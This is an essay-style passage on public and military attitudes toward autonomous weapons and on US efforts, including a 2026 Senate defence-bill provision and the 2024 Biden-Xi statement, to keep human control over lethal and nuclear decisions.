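Public opposition to autonomous weapons is broad. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports an online poll in 28 countries, commissioned by a campaign against the weapons, in which 62 per cent opposed using them, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were unsure. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports a 2013 survey in which 26 per cent of Americans at least somewhat supported using them. Military personnel were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed.

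In two survey experiments, Horowitz tested whether this opposition would survive competition. He randomly assigned some Americans to read that other countries were developing autonomous weapons, and others to read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. A control group received no such information. The control group mostly opposed the weapons, as in the 2013 survey, but support rose significantly when the weapons seemed necessary. When people hear that adversaries already have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away", Horowitz said in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

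The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticised these conditions in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He conceded that he had not tested weapons that were clearly worse and that his sample did not represent the whole population. The experiments still suggest that public opinion would not long restrain a government that could point to a rival's weapons. Horowitz and Maxey add in *Morally Opposed?* (2020) that some of the opposition may come from doubts that the weapons work, which successful use would weaken.

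A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China gives weaker evidence that rivalry drives opinion. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks affected support for these weapons in similar ways in all four countries, though support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was an aggressive state or a terrorist group made no significant difference.

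Officers' opinions may matter more, because officers would have to use the weapons. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer who has surveyed officers at the army's and navy's war colleges, describes a "trust paradox" in which officers can support adopting AI weapons they do not trust. We would expect this if they feared falling behind, although they could also give the same answers out of obedience to official policy.

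### Rules that still require human judgment

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive does not ban these weapons but requires senior officials to review many of them, and the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. According to the compulsion view, governments will use such a waiver when a war goes badly.

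In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put the requirement into law through the annual defence bill. The committee's text would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selects targets. The military would also have to log failures and near misses, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in authority over lethal force.

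The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It would also give important work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee was trying to regulate autonomy while encouraging it, since a weapon that chooses its own targets could satisfy these rules as long as someone can watch it and stop it.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong rules. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still weighing what to put in the bill.

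The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can endorse human control, but they gave up little, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, proposed further steps in September 2026. The Lima statement and the Senate's nuclear provision both cover the decision to fire, but not the software a president might rely on to learn that missiles are on their way.
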